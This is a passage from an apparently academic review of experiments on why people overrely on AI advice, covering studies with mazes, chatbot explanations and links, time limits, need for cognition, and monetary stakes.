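The blue path is a poor test of whether easier checking reduces overreliance, because the colour appeared only when the AI was wrong. Anyone who noticed this during practice could reject the suggestion whenever the colour appeared, without checking anything. Designers probably couldn't use it either, because the AI would have to detect its own errors to colour them, and it could then give a different answer.

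### What people will give up for an explanation

The fifth experiment used the effort-discounting method to measure how much 76 people valued explanations. After some practice, participants chose between two ways of doing a maze. They could work with the AI's suggestion alone and earn 100 credits for a right answer, or get an explanation as well and earn less. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. The offer then went up if they declined the explanation and down if they took it, and after five choices it should have settled near the point where they had no preference. The value of the explanation is 100 minus that final offer.

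Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a binary search, in which each new offer is halfway between the highest offer the person has declined and the lowest one the person has taken. In the formula they print, however, the next offer is halfway between the current offer and 100 if the person declines the explanation, and halfway between the current offer and the previous one if the person takes it.

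Suppose someone is willing to work with an explanation for 70 credits or more. The table follows this person through both procedures.

| Choice | Offer in a binary search | Response | Offer under the printed formula | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Declines | 50 | Declines |
| 2 | 75 | Takes it | 75 | Takes it |
| 3 | 62.5 | Declines | 62.5 | Declines |
| 4 | 68.8 | Declines | 81.3 | Takes it |
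| 5 | 71.9 | Takes it | 71.9 | Takes it |
| Final offer | 70.3 | | 76.6 | |

The binary search gives the correct value for the explanation, about 30 credits, while the printed formula gives 23. The formula goes wrong after the third choice, when the offer jumps to 81.3 although the person has already accepted 75, and after the fifth, when the offer rises although the person has just taken the explanation twice in a row. In the simplest case, someone who takes the explanation at 50 and again at 25 should next see an offer of 12.5, but the formula gives 37.5. A person who took the explanation every time would finish at 32.8, so the formula cannot give a value above about 67 credits.

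This may be only a misprint. If the experiment's software used the same formula, the results would tend to understate the value of every kind of explanation, so the comparisons would probably still hold.

Those comparisons came out as predicted. On medium mazes, a highlighted path was worth 18.6 credits more than a written one (9.5 to 27.8). Going by the workshop version's figures, that is about 25 credits compared with 7. A highlighted path was also worth 17.0 credits more on medium mazes than on small ones (5.2 to 28.7), or about 27 compared with 10. The difference in money was proportionally larger, because 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on small ones. Participants gave up about 2.7 cents for a highlighted path through a medium maze and half a cent for one through a small maze.

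Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as evidence that overreliance is a strategic decision. But the experiment measured how much people value explanations, and someone can value a highlighted path without using it to catch errors, perhaps because it is reassuring or makes the maze more pleasant to look at. The method also shows people two options with their prices and asks them to choose. Dual-process theorists doubt that people weigh effort against reward without being prompted when an answer appears on the screen.

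### Effort, ability and surprise

A larger maze takes more effort to solve and is also easier to get wrong. The screening ensured this by keeping a medium or large maze only if at least one of the six testers had failed to solve it. Some participants must have tried and failed to solve a large maze, then accepted the AI's suggestion. That counts as overreliance, though these people neither skipped the analysis nor judged it too much trouble.

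The pilot results put a rough limit on how much overreliance inability can explain. People working alone solved 83.5% of mazes across the three sizes. If each size counted equally and people solved every small and medium maze, they must have solved 3 × 83.5 − 200, or about 50%, of the large ones. So at most about half of the attempts on large mazes failed. Even if everyone who failed copied the AI, inability would produce overreliance of only about 50%, below the 67% estimated for large mazes without a path. Inability could explain much of the overreliance on large mazes, but probably not all of it.

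The highlighted path also helps people who could not have checked the AI's advice without it. The fall in overreliance from 67% to 27% therefore includes both these people and those for whom the path only made checking easier.

A dual-process theorist can still say that seeing a line drawn through a wall made people doubt the AI's answer and start analyzing it. That would also explain why written paths did not help, since a list of directions with one impossible step looks like any other list. If so, overreliance should be lower when the explanation makes the error more striking, and the explanations did rank in that order.

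The mazes on which the AI was right would be more informative. Nothing on those mazes looks wrong, so nothing should prompt doubt. If people had decided that a highlighted path was easy enough to check, they would trace it there as well, and eye-tracking could show whether they did. The maze experiments mainly recorded which exit people chose. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review that separates being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, describes this gap as common. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, only six examine checking, and the maze experiments are not among them.

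### Tasks without a visible wall

Mazes are unusually easy to check. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right, and a path that crosses a wall is wrong. Few explanations in medicine, law or everyday life offer such proof. A program that highlights a shadow on an X-ray shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumour.

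*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) builds a general theory on this difference. It argues that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Being easy to understand or true to the AI's reasoning is not enough. It also argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. If Fok is right, the maze experiments are sound, but their results apply to a rare kind of task.

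Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered plans for two studies with a more ordinary task. People answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and for some of them the text behind the AI's answer was highlighted. The researchers saw no large effect, stopped both studies early and did not report the figures. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to search. In the group that had long passages and no highlights, 7 of 17 people in one study and at least 17 of 57 in the other said that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. If skimming was already quick, highlights could not save much work. This explanation is reasonable and fits their theory, but they arrived at it after seeing the results, and then chose a task on which effort could vary more. The evidence that easier checking reduces overreliance would be stronger if they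 had found it without changing the task.

### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

Chatbots nearly always give reasons for their answers, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of both on 308 people. Each person answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading a prepared answer to each from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answer came with an explanation of a paragraph or less, three links to relevant websites, both, or neither.

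| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The overreliance rates look very high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had got right. Each question had two options, so people would have given the same wrong answers as Theta more than half the time without seeing its answers. The differences between the rows are therefore more useful than the rates. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People agreed more often with right answers than with wrong ones only in the two rows with links.

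Some of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The contradictions arose by accident in only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations, so the difference might partly reflect those three questions. Still, it fits the maze results well. A contradiction reveals an error much as a path through a wall does, and every wrong path in the mazes revealed its error, while most of Theta's wrong explanations did not. This suggests why explanations worked so much better in the mazes.

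The links seem to support the effort-cost explanation, since a link makes an answer easier to check. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and people opened a link on only about a quarter of the questions that had any. Those who clicked took 2.1 minutes on a question instead of 1.1, and got 60.1% of questions right instead of 49.2%. If clicking caused the whole difference, and people valued their time at the study's pay rate of $14.70 an hour, the extra minute cost them 24.5 cents and raised their accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. A right answer would then have to be worth about $2.25 to make the click worthwhile. Participants earned a flat fee and got nothing extra for right answers, so most had no financial reason to click.

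People clicked the links about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong, and 234 of the 308 clicked on either none or all four of the questions that had links. That looks more like a personal habit or a fixed attitude to effort than weighing up each question separately.

Links seem to have helped even people who did not click them. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% when they had links but did not click, and 37.0% when they clicked. Because people rarely clicked, over two fifths of the improvement came from cases in which nobody opened a link, assuming that people who clicked and people who didn't would otherwise have done equally well. Easier checking cannot explain an improvement among people who did not check. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have encouraged slow, careful thinking, which is a dual-process explanation.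 Participants spent longer on questions with links, most of all when Theta was wrong.

When Theta got a question wrong, people who opened a link on that question still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the websites were mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant figure or trusted Theta's reading of it.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that features that make checking easier work more reliably than general warnings that an AI can make mistakes. They base this largely on the links and contradictions in this one experiment, so their review adds little independent support.

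### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed most of the work of loading, reading and searching a linked website. Their 208 participants judged eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents the model had used by clicking boxes on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

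This time, 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. They earned a flat fee, as in Theta's case, so better pay for accuracy can't explain the checking. The boxes looked the same whether the verdict was right or wrong, so an odd-looking error can't have prompted the clicks either. If people accepted advice because checking never occurred to them, most of these boxes should have stayed closed. Among the experiments that make checking easier, this one has the result that is hardest to reconcile with the dual-process explanation.

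The experiment is not a clean test, however. Warren and colleagues told participants that their task was to decide whether to rely on the AI, and after each claim asked which information they had used, with "evidence" among the options. Both the instruction and the question could have prompted people to look at the evidence. In early trials, people simply read the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. They also had no comparison group with evidence that was harder to reach. The contrast with Theta's unopened links is between two experiments that differed in many ways, including the stakes of the questions.

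People also seem to have checked more when checking would tell them more. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict and the percentage, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's certainty. Participants who trusted the AI more also reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). The effort-cost explanation predicts both patterns, because people have less reason to check when they already have a summary of the evidence or expect the AI to be right. But people who relied on a general impression of the AI would also show the second pattern.

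Even with all this checking, participants still accepted 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, along with 73.4% of the right ones. The differences between the groups could have been due to chance, so people who read less because they had an explanation did not clearly do worse. When people have looked at the evidence and still accept a wrong verdict, neither a lack of thought nor the effort of clicking is a good explanation. They may have misread the documents, or the documents may not have settled the question.

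### More accurate models, less visible errors

If checking depends on how well an AI's reasons expose its mistakes, it matters whether those reasons are improving. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a way to measure this. A rater first judges whether an answer is right from the answer alone, and then a rater judges it with the AI's justification as well. This gives four kinds of case, since the AI may be right or wrong, and the first judgment may be right or wrong. The measure, *v*<sub>bal</sub>, is the average of the four accuracy rates that raters reach with the justification:

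*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

Someone who accepts every AI answer gets the same *v*<sub>bal</sub> as someone who guesses at random, because each kind of case counts equally. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts all its answers judges 90% of them correctly. But this person scores 1 in the two kinds of case where the AI is right and 0 in the two where it is wrong, so their *v*<sub>bal</sub> is 0.5.

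In one test, 19 students judged an AI's answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could easily be chance, but the working did not help much. These students could already do the problems fairly well, so they are a little like people given a highlighted path through a small maze.

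For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, after finding that their judgments agreed moderately well with the students'. Across seven AI models and five sets of questions in mathematics and general knowledge, the more accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This loss occurred mainly on wrong answers. Training one model on people's preferences between answers, which generally makes text more fluent and agreeable, reduced the share of initially missed errors that raters later caught from 72% to 60%.

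Part of this may be unavoidable, because a more accurate model no longer makes the simple mistakes, and those it still makes are probably harder to spot. The strongest models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones could behave differently. If the pattern holds, though, checking becomes less useful for two reasons as an AI improves. There are fewer errors to find, and a person who looks for them is less likely to find them.

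Zhu and colleagues found that two methods that brought in new information made errors easier to catch, while rewording justifications or adding honest expressions of doubt did not. For mathematics, the model compared its working with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they differed. For factual questions, it rewrote its justification using the results of an outside fact-check.

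## Experiments with time limits and measures of how people think

Several experiments reduced overreliance by making advice easier to check. Others gave people less time. Both explanations predict more overreliance under time pressure, so the most useful results are those where time pressure made no difference or led people to rely less on the AI.

### A chatbot with tempting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Participants typed in their answers, and most could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) next to the question as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly, at random, with a short explanation each time. The wrong answer was always the tempting one, such as "10 cents" on a puzzle like the bat and the ball.

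Study 1 took place in a laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 had no chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% overreliance rate covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot, and it overstates how often the chatbot misled them. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, but they could affect only the 52.8% of puzzles where people asked. On those puzzles, they lowered accuracy by 14.3/0.528, or about 27 points. So in roughly a third of the cases where someone followed a wrong answer (27/79.8), the chatbot replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In the others, the person would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway.

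### When the AI agrees with intuition

The chatbot's wrong answers were also the intuitive ones, so the experiment cannot separate participants' trust in the chatbot from trust in their own first thought. A participant might think "10 cents", ask the chatbot and read "10 cents". Shaw and Nave count this as cognitive surrender, but the participant may have asked in order to check.

Suppose this person was 60% sure of "10 cents" and believes that the chatbot is right 80% of the time. Even if they assume that a mistaken chatbot would also say "10 cents", its agreement raises the odds that the answer is right from 60:40 to (60 × 0.8):(40 × 0.2), or 6:1. They are now 86% sure, and stopping there is reasonable given what they believe. A dual-process theorist using De Neys's model would instead say that the chatbot's agreement strengthens the wrong intuition, so the person never becomes uncertain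 enough to start analyzing the problem.

Agreement with intuition can't fully explain why people followed the chatbot, since they followed it even more often when its answer was right and contradicted the tempting one. But some of them had presumably solved the puzzle already, and others may have recognised that the chatbot's argument was sound.

Experts do seem to be influenced by whether an AI agrees with them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They moved closer to the AI's estimate and felt more confident when it was similar to their own earlier one, including when both were wrong.

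People can also accept wrong advice without intuition leading them to it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rate their confidence. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, which argued for an assigned answer for up to five minutes. When a model argued against a correct answer, an estimated 82% of people who had been 50% sure and 60% of those who had been 90% sure switched to the wrong one.

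Those people had given the arguments some thought. Participants asked probing questions in about half of all the conversations. If someone questions a false argument and then believes it, they tried to check it and failed, which is closer to inability than to either of the two main explanations.

Shaw and Nave could remove the confound by having the chatbot give wrong answers that tempt nobody, such as 20 cents for the ball. If people followed these as often as the intuitive "10 cents", they would be adopting the chatbot's answers with little or no checking. If they followed them much less often, their own intuition must be part of the reason they accepted the wrong answers in the original experiment.

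### A 30-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and gave another 257 people no time limit. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed its right answers | 80.3% | 67.4% |
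| Followed its wrong answers | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit clearly interfered with reasoning, since accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 points. Yet people did not consult the chatbot more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as before. They followed its right answers less often, but this drop is hard to interpret because Shaw and Nave scored anyone who ran out of time as wrong, and some of those people had probably consulted the chatbot but not managed to type its answer. Shaw and Nave report only one test of how people followed the advice. It tested whether the limit made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, and the result could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

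Neither explanation predicted this, but both can fit it. According to the dual-process explanation, people weren't analysing the chatbot's answers even with unlimited time, so a limit could do little to reduce their analysis. The effort-cost explanation can account for the result because asking a chatbot a question, waiting and reading the reply also take time, so the limit made it harder to use the AI as well as to think.

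When Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, time pressure looked more harmful. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, those under the time limit rejected its answer and found the correct one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less than the others. Their odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 3.2 times as high, although the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.03 to 9.88). But about 8 of those 12 points came from cases in which people did not follow the chatbot and still got the puzzle wrong, which may include running out of time. Only about 4 came from following the chatbot more often. Time pressure seems mainly to have made people worse at solving the puzzle after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

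### Limits on advice that is already on the screen

The results differ when people don't have to ask for the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation. Time pressure came from two countdowns, one for the whole session and one of 60 seconds per alien, which people could overrun.

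In an experiment with 316 people, some worked under countdowns for 20 minutes and others had no countdowns. When the AI's recommendation appeared with the question, overreliance was 41% without countdowns and 59% with them. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, overreliance was 36% without countdowns and 44% with them.

These rates count accepting an inferior medicine as overreliance, but accepting one was often sensible. Swaroop and colleagues scored the best medicine as 1 and an inferior one as a half. When participants saw the recommendation first, time pressure lowered the average score per alien from 0.77 to 0.74 but cut the time per alien from 76 seconds to 41. Over 20 minutes, that comes to roughly 22 points instead of 12. Participants were supposed to treat as many aliens as possible, so the extra speed more than made up for accepting more of the AI's mistakes.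 We would expect this result if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, although people who had stopped analysing would also have sped up.

An earlier experiment, with 159 people, switched the clocks on and off every five minutes and found no reliable rise in overreliance (51% without the clocks, 56% with them). The comparison failed because once people had worked with the clocks on, they kept working fast when the clocks were off. They may have learned that they could do well enough with less checking, or formed a habit of working fast.

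Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time more precisely. They trained 47 people to predict from a student's record whether the student would pass a class, then showed them an AI's prediction with each new record. On eight of the 36 test questions, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction, so people who had learned the task had good reason to disagree. Each question stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. People accepted 52% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 33% at 25. On the other questions, they disagreed with about 10% of the AI's predictions at every time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

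Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which people start from a number or answer they have been given and adjust away from it too little. Each adjustment takes effort, so stopping early can be a rational trade of accuracy for time. They also describe the decision with a formula, which in simplified form is

odds = (odds from the record)^α × (odds from the AI)^β

An ideal reasoner gives both the record and the AI's prediction their proper weight (α = β = 1). Suppose a record makes failing six times as likely as passing, but an AI that is right 80% of the time, and so carries odds of 4 to 1, predicts a pass. The ideal reasoner compares 6 with 4 and rejects the prediction. Someone who gives the AI double weight (β = 2) squares its odds, compares 6 with 16, and accepts the prediction. Someone who gives the AI its proper weight but takes in only part of the record (α = 0.5) compares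 √6, or about 2.4, with 4 and also accepts it. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show whether people deferred too much to the AI or read too little of the record.

A second experiment, with 479 people, suggests that time was not the main problem. The table covers questions that the AI answered incorrectly and with low internal confidence.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
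| AI's prediction, about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's prediction, 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction, 25 seconds, and a label saying its confidence was low | 43.8% |

Seven more seconds made almost no difference, and people with the AI did far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds without it. The label helped more. In terms of the checking rule, it indicated that an error was likely and a check was worth making, while a dual-process theorist would call it a cue for doubt. Another, simpler cause is that the researchers had deliberately told participants the AI was 85% accurate, when it was right on only about 60% of the test questions, so anyone who believed them had good reason to defer to it.

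Professionals under time pressure also gave an AI slightly more weight. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues report further results from what appears to be the same experiment with pathology staff, in which half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), participants averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, or about 7%. The 280 include all the cases where the AI was right, so this figure isn't an overreliance rate. No participants repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may have occurred only because people seldom give the same estimate twice.

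People in a hurry seem to favor whichever answer is easiest to get. They accepted more wrong advice when it was already in front of them, but didn't consult a chatbot more when they had to ask it. Swaroop and colleagues also describe work by Cao and others in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less, so they kept their original answer. These results could arise because people default to intuition or because they choose the answer that takes the least further work.

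### Adding to the mental load

Psychologists who study reasoning often restrict analytical thinking by giving people a second task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, instead of a time limit. This has an advantage for research on AI advice, because a memory task takes up working memory without making the chatbot slower to use. None of the experiments above included a memory task, but the older research on automation found more complacency when operators had several tasks at once.

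The advice itself can also add to mental load. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which people took less advice from algorithms when the recommendations took more effort to process. Extra load therefore doesn't always increase reliance. People can save effort by copying the AI when the question is tiring, or by ignoring the advice when that is the tiring part. The effort-cost explanation accounts for this easily. The dual-process explanation can account for it only with the added assumption that advice must be easy to absorb before it can become the default.

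### Speed and confidence

Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more also answered faster. The reported correlations are too close to zero to match their significance levels, so only their direction is usable. The same people tended to overrely in both halves of a session. The difference in speed fits either explanation, because anyone who rejects the advice has to take time to find another answer.

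Slow acceptance of wrong advice is more informative. Swaroop and colleagues cite a clinical annotation study by Levy and others in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong and were still less accurate on them. They may have sensed a problem and failed to resolve it, like people who hesitate over the bat-and-ball question and then give the incorrect answer, "10 cents". Or the AI may have made its errors on cases that take longer to judge anyway.

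In the alien task, eye-tracking could show whether people looked at the rules before accepting an answer. But it couldn't show whether those who never looked didn't think to or chose not to. Skitka faced the same ambiguity with the flight instruments.

Measuring confidence helps avoid this problem, because people who skip a check to save effort should be no surer of the answer than they are of the AI. In Shaw and Nave's Study 1, average confidence was 65.3% without the chatbot and 77.0% with it. Accuracy rose by much less, from 45.8% to about 51% when right and wrong advice are averaged. Confidence also did not fall reliably among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

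So people did not notice the errors, but their average confidence of 77% was well short of certainty. People who thought the chatbot was right roughly four times in five, and did not check further, would report about that much confidence. The average could equally come from a mix of people who were certain and people who were guessing. Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with a rating scale and did not ask how often participants expected the chatbot to be right, so we can't compare confidence with expected accuracy to separate the two explanations.

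Advice also raised confidence in other experiments. The pathology staff rated their confidence at 3.30 out of 5 when working alone and 3.64 with the AI. They relied on the AI less if they were more confident alone, and more if they were more confident with it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the effect in its title even when the advice is wrong and accuracy is rewarded. If advice removes people's doubts before they have examined it, that supports the dual-process explanation. But people who trust the adviser should also become more confident after hearing its advice, as in the example of the two matching answers.

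### Need for cognition

If people overrely on AI because they fail to think, those who enjoy thinking should overrely less. Several of the experiments used a short questionnaire to measure this enjoyment, called need for cognition.

| Experiment | Result for people with a higher need for cognition |
|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, meals | Gained more from forcing on the full two-part decision |
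| Vasconcelos and colleagues, mazes | No sign of the predicted difference in how much explanations helped |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong; no reliable difference in following it |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | No reliable difference in consulting or following |
| Swaroop and colleagues, aliens | No reliable link with overreliance |
| Jones and colleagues, conversations | Less often persuaded, by 3.9 points per standard deviation |

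The results conflict less than they seem to. In Study 1, a one standard deviation increase in need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 0.74. The 95% interval ran from 0.36 to 1.51, so the study could have missed a large effect. With all three studies pooled, the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it were multiplied by 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64). People who enjoy thinking also did better in Study 1 partly because they asked the chatbot less and so saw fewer of its wrong answers.

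Swaroop and colleagues suggest that their task was enough like a game to engage everyone, and they used only four questions to measure how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People who dislike such thinking may also not have minded tracing a path through a maze.

A link between need for cognition and resistance to wrong advice fits the dual-process and effort-cost explanations equally well. People who score high on need for cognition could resist wrong advice because they are more inclined to start analysing, or because the effort of thinking bothers them less. Suppose a check is worth 9 cents, and the effort bothers one person as much as losing 5 cents and another as much as losing 12. The first will check and the second won't, although both weighed the effort against the benefit in the same way.

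Ability could produce a similar pattern, since people who like puzzles may be better at them. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people with higher scores on a short intelligence test also corrected the chatbot more often. But need for cognition was only weakly related to those scores in Study 1, so it probably isn't just another measure of intelligence.

Researchers could learn more from the questionnaire by also varying how much effort checking takes. Under the effort-cost explanation, need for cognition should matter most for checks of middling difficulty, because almost everyone would make a check that takes a second and almost nobody would make one that takes ten minutes. If people who score low fail to start analysing at all, as the dual-process explanation suggests, they should skip even the one-second check. Bolenz and colleagues found that need for cognition did not explain differences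 in how much people adjust their effort to the stakes, so a high score may show that someone likes to think but not that they choose well when to do it.

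## Experiments that change rewards and stakes

The most direct way to test the effort-cost explanation is to change how much people earn for a right answer. A highlighted path or a link may save people work, but it may also catch their eye. Extra pay doesn't change the question, the advice or the work of checking. If people weigh the benefit of checking against the effort, higher pay should make them check more and accept fewer wrong answers.

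Both explanations can account for a fall in overreliance when pay rises. The errors people still make at high pay are more informative, because the effort of checking no longer explains why people skip a check that is clearly worth it.

### One cent or fifty cents a maze

In their fourth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 114 people large mazes, and half of them also saw the AI's path highlighted. Everyone earned $0.01 for each right answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other, in random order. The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes.

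Overreliance fell when the pay rose. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at one cent as at 50 cents (a difference of 0.93 in log-odds, interval 0.41 to 1.46). Someone who accepted 67% of wrong suggestions at one cent would accept about 45% at 50 cents. Highlighting the path through the maze had a larger effect in the same experiment. The odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 12 times as high without the highlighting.

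Each person worked at both rates and got no feedback in between, so differences in ability or a changed opinion of the AI probably don't explain the fall. But the contrast between the rates may have exaggerated it. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose this design because people judge a gain against a reference point, and 50 cents looks generous next to one cent. People may also have taken the higher rate as a sign of which mazes the researchers wanted them to take seriously.

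This experiment could test a sharper prediction of the checking rule. Suppose the time a person needs to trace a highlighted path is worth 5 cents to them, and the time to solve a large maze unaided is worth 20. If the AI is right three quarters of the time, a check that catches 90% of errors is worth about 11 cents at the higher pay rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. Higher pay should make people who have the path check more, and make little difference to the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues give a single estimate for both groups, so their results don't test this prediction.

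### Pay combined with feedback

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 450 online participants solved puzzles and could consult an unreliable chatbot. One group earned $0.20 for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether their answer was correct. The other group received no bonus or feedback.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time with pay and feedback, compared with 20.0% without. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). So they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just warier of it, although they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

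The experiment can't show that pay caused this, because feedback alone could have done so. Someone who copies the chatbot and then reads that the answer was wrong learns that the chatbot makes mistakes. Feedback also teaches people that these puzzles contain traps, which helps them with or without a chatbot. Testing one group with only pay and another with only feedback would separate the two effects. Shaw and Nave could also look at each person's first puzzle, which they solved after being promised pay but before getting any feedback.

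People with rewards were also better at the puzzles themselves. On the one puzzle that each person did without the chatbot, accuracy was 42.4% in the group without rewards and 64.2% in the group with them. This changes the meaning of the higher override rate, because someone who has solved a puzzle can see that the chatbot's answer is wrong. A better measure of harm is how far people fell below their accuracy alone. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy was 30.7% without rewards and 45.5% with them, so wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the group without rewards and 19 in the group with them. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

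Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found something similar with practice instead of pay. People judged the accuracy of AI-written sentences, alone or with an AI fact-checker. With practice, people working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% over the full set of sentences, so they had more right answers to lose to bad advice. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, seeing its evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made no clear difference to overall accuracy at first, but after the practice it made people less accurate than they were without help.

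### Paying people to admit ignorance

Shaw and Nave recorded only whether people's answers were right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro also counted how often people declined to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that their language model would invent an answer. From the second experiment on, they showed recorded wrong answers to everyone who asked for advice.

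The first two experiments had no stakes. People without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half of the participants gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants in the second experiment with recorded answers also rated their confidence. The last two experiments repeated the pay rule at every question, and the final one displayed the AI's answer automatically. The table shows each result without stakes, then with them.

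| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With confidence ratings (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| With reminders of the stakes (843) | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| With automatic advice (853) | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes made people ask for advice less often, on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 in one experiment and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in another. When advice appeared automatically, nobody could avoid seeing the wrong answer, but stakes still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%, so more people must have rejected that answer. They could have looked the film up, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. If stakes had led many people to use a search engine, accuracy should also have risen among people without AI. It did not in the last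 two experiments, so it is more likely that people stuck with what they remembered.

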